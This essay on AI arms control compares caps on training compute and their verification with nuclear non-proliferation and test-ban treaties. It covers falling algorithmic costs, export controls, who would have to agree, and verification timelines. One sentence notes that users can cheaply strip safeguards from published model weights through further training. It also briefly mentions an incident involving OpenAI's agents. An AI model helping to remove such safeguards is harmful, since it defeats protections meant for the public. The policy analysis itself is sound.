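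Nuclear controls also fell short of the standard that AI Frontiers sets. Abdul Qadeer Khan's network sold centrifuge technology across several continents, and R. Scott Kemp thinks nearly any state could now build a simple centrifuge without imports. The main effect of nuclear export controls was delay, and chip controls could have the same effect. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium because it is a reusable machine that can serve many purposes.

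Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their chips so that people could go on using existing AI. They acknowledge that a country leaving their agreement could then restart large-scale training quickly, just as a state with an enrichment industry has a short breakout time. If governments instead destroyed the chips and the chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

### How better algorithms weaken a cap

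The more serious difference is that the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Suppose that governments cap training at 10²⁶ operations, and that better algorithms halve the computation needed each year. After three years, a developer who obeys the cap can build a model that would once have taken

2³ × 10²⁶ = 8 × 10²⁶ operations.

The measured rate is faster. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year. The table shows the ability a legal training run could reach, measured by the computation needed to reach that ability when the cap began.

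| Years after the cap | If the need halves each year | If it falls to a third each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 8 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁸ |

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose has the same problem. Its ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, and runs below 10²² need no approval. If the need falls to a third each year, the time until an unmonitored run can match a run that the treaty banned at the start is

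log(100) / log(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

The limit of 16 chips would weaken too. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Three years later, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about 27 days.

Bomb designers have not been able to reduce the material they need at a comparable rate. If the plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen by two-thirds each year from the six kilograms used at Nagasaki, a bomb in 1948 would have needed only 220 grams. The physics of the chain reaction does not allow savings on that scale, and the IAEA still uses eight kilograms as its planning figure for one bomb.

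The rate for AI is an average, and a single invention can bring much faster progress. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Their study also predates the acceleration that Amodei described in September 2026, so the current rate may be higher. Daley points out that a training cap has another gap, because developers can make some models more capable without a new training run by letting them compute for longer when they answer.

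Governments could lower the cap every year, but Scher and colleagues warn that this would eventually require monitoring home computers. They therefore also want to restrict research into better algorithms. Inspectors would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers, and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

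Restricting AI research would go much further than any test ban, since even the CTBT lets weapon scientists continue their research in laboratories. Secrecy about bomb research during the Second World War is a closer precedent, but Soviet spies defeated it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 paper, notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a limit on chips would slow research too. It also predicts that AI will automate much of the work. Inspectors could then no longer rely on interviews with a small group of experts, although the AI systems doing the research would still need chips to run on.

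### The line between civil and military use

Klyman and Piliero argue that non-proliferation works because nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military use. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. They see no such line in AI, since a model that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. AI Frontiers adds that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.

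They are right about AI but overstate how clearly civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are separated, since any country with its own enrichment plant could use it to make either reactor fuel or weapons material.

A cap on training avoids the question of purpose because it applies to every large run, no matter who carries it out or why. In this respect it is closer to the CTBT, which bans civil explosions as well as weapon tests, than to the NPT. But governments lost little by giving up civil explosions, and the losses from a cap on AI would be much larger. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and Scher and colleagues list lost benefits and costs to industry among the drawbacks of the treaty they propose.

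Some critics reject the whole approach for this reason. The National Institute for Public Policy calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a kind of weapon that governments can count and limit. This criticism is most convincing against plans to cap models as treaties capped missiles. It is less convincing against Amodei's plan, which would impose tests and time limits on the most advanced models before companies go further.

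Hickey (2024), also covered in Hatz's review, proposes making permitted AI systems easier to distinguish from forbidden ones, so that inspectors would have something definite to check. The study draws on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, whose inspectors had a sensor for recognising banned missiles. Nobody has yet shown how to make that distinction for a general-purpose AI model, whose uses depend largely on what people ask of it.

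### Who would have to agree

In 1963 three governments could end most atmospheric testing because they conducted most of it. AI development, however, is led by companies. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, think that the leading laboratories can now change international security faster than states can write rules. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic has said that a real slowdown would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped.

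Governments can make laws for the companies on their territory, so the number of companies is less of an obstacle than it seems. Baker notes that nuclear agreements also restrict private industry. Klyman and Piliero suggest copying a rule from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which holds each country responsible for what its companies do. Only a few countries matter for now. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could persuade or pressure almost every other country to join.

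Coe and Vaynman theorize in their work on the NPT that such a coalition can last only if it has to stop few states. That was true of nuclear weapons partly because each new nuclear state had to obtain its own fissile material. But once an AI developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run them, and users can cheaply remove many of the safeguards through further training. The number of actors a coalition would have to stop would therefore depend on what companies had already released.

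A treaty that limits new training does nothing about models already in circulation. Scher and colleagues accept this but think it is a reason to act before anyone trains a model that is dangerous in itself. After that, governments would have to control who runs models as well as who trains them, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

### Agreement on the danger

Everyone could see what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, but several works that Hatz reviewed argue that governments have no comparable agreement about the danger of AI. Experts are also divided. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that surpasses people at all tasks, while the majority put the chance lower. In 2025, AI Frontiers called superintelligence "an ambiguous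 and unproven concept" and said that the risk of AI helping unskilled people build weapons of mass destruction deserved attention but might be only hypothetical.

The gap has narrowed since then, as Burnham's speech and the July letter show. The nuclear record is also a reason not to expect too much from agreement. In 1946 no government doubted the bomb's power, and the Baruch Plan still failed. The first test-ban treaty came 17 years later, after fallout alarmed the public and the Cuban missile crisis alarmed leaders.

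The political case for a test ban was easier to make because fallout could be measured and came from tests that governments were already carrying out. The worst dangers of AI are still forecasts. The incident involving OpenAI's agents may be the nearest thing so far to the Bravo accident of 1954, which made fallout a worldwide issue. But the OpenAI incident hurt nobody and did little damage, and Amodei's argument for pacing rests on what a more capable swarm could do in 6 to 12 months. Panda adds that governments tend to plan for the worst when they face great uncertainty, and that reliable information about a rival can prevent costly overreactions. By that reasoning, rivals who disagree about the ultimate danger could still benefit from knowing what the other is building.

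Rival countries could also share safety technology. The United States let the Soviet Union learn about permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. Jason Matheny, a former deputby national security adviser, has said that AI needs an equivalent that a country would want its competitors to have. Ding (2024), reviewed by Hatz, found that sharing is harder when the technology is complex, because each side has to reveal more about its own systems. A method for making AI models safer might well reveal how to make them more capable.

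### Whether a lead lasts

AI Frontiers also argues against the nuclear analogy on the grounds that even one crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat a state, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. But this difference may make an agreement easier to reach. Daley reasons that governments will accept monitoring if a small lead brings no lasting advantage, since each then gains more from early warning than it loses by giving up surprise. If being first could bring permanent dominance, the leader would have little reason to let rivals monitor it.

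The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. Leads in AI have been shorter. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Ord (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from the wartime atomic project, where spies passed on key ideas despite extreme secrecy. Hatz reports that Ord therefore warns against leaving safety work until just before the most powerful AI arrives, because rivals close behind would leave little time for it.

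AI that improves itself could make cheating on a ban harder to deter. If a developer's models speed up its own research, a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking. A government could then hope to gain so much by cheating that no threat of punishment would deter it, and by the time others found out, they might be too weak to punish it. No comparable problem arose under the nuclear treaties, because having the bomb first did not help the United States stop the Soviet Union from building one.

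Countries' views of a limit also depend on who is ahead, as they did in the test-ban talks. Scher and colleagues expect the United States to lose its lead in AI under their treaty, because American companies could no longer extend that lead. Chinese leaders might see the treaty as a new Baruch Plan, since American companies would keep any stronger models they had already trained.

The National Institute for Public Policy argues that China gains by slowing everyone else while it tries to catch up. Amodei would reduce that risk by keeping export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China on safety. This could make a deal harder to reach, for the reason Boudreaux and colleagues give. But letting rivals catch up is dangerous too. Stafford and colleagues (2022) modelled a race between developers and found that closely matched competitors were especially dangerous. They also found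 that safety research can raise overall risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

### How long preparation takes

Anthropic has cited the 1987 missile treaty as proof that countries can verify limits on a complex technology. But the company also said that such verification systems took decades to build and added, "We don't have that long" (quoted by CFR). The test-ban record supports that timescale, since an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that the CTBT's monitoring system later used.

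Supporters of verification conclude that the technical work should start before a treaty exists. Panda recommends this even if an agreement seems politically unlikely, and Baker would begin with a limited system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they had the will. Daley suggests short trials in which companies, agencies and independent scientists test what a monitoring method can detect and what secrets it reveals. The Washington-based Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the United States to prepare verification measures through its existing AI talks with China. According to Amodei, the two countries have already taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

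*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how inspectors could locate chips and confirm that nobody is using them for a large training run, but it assumes strong political support for an agreement. Panda thinks that politics, at home and abroad, was the main obstacle to nuclear verification and will probably be the main one for AI. The Group of Scientific Experts had given negotiators a tested basis for a monitoring network by the time talks on the CTBT began in 1994, but the US Senate still rejected the treaty in 1999.
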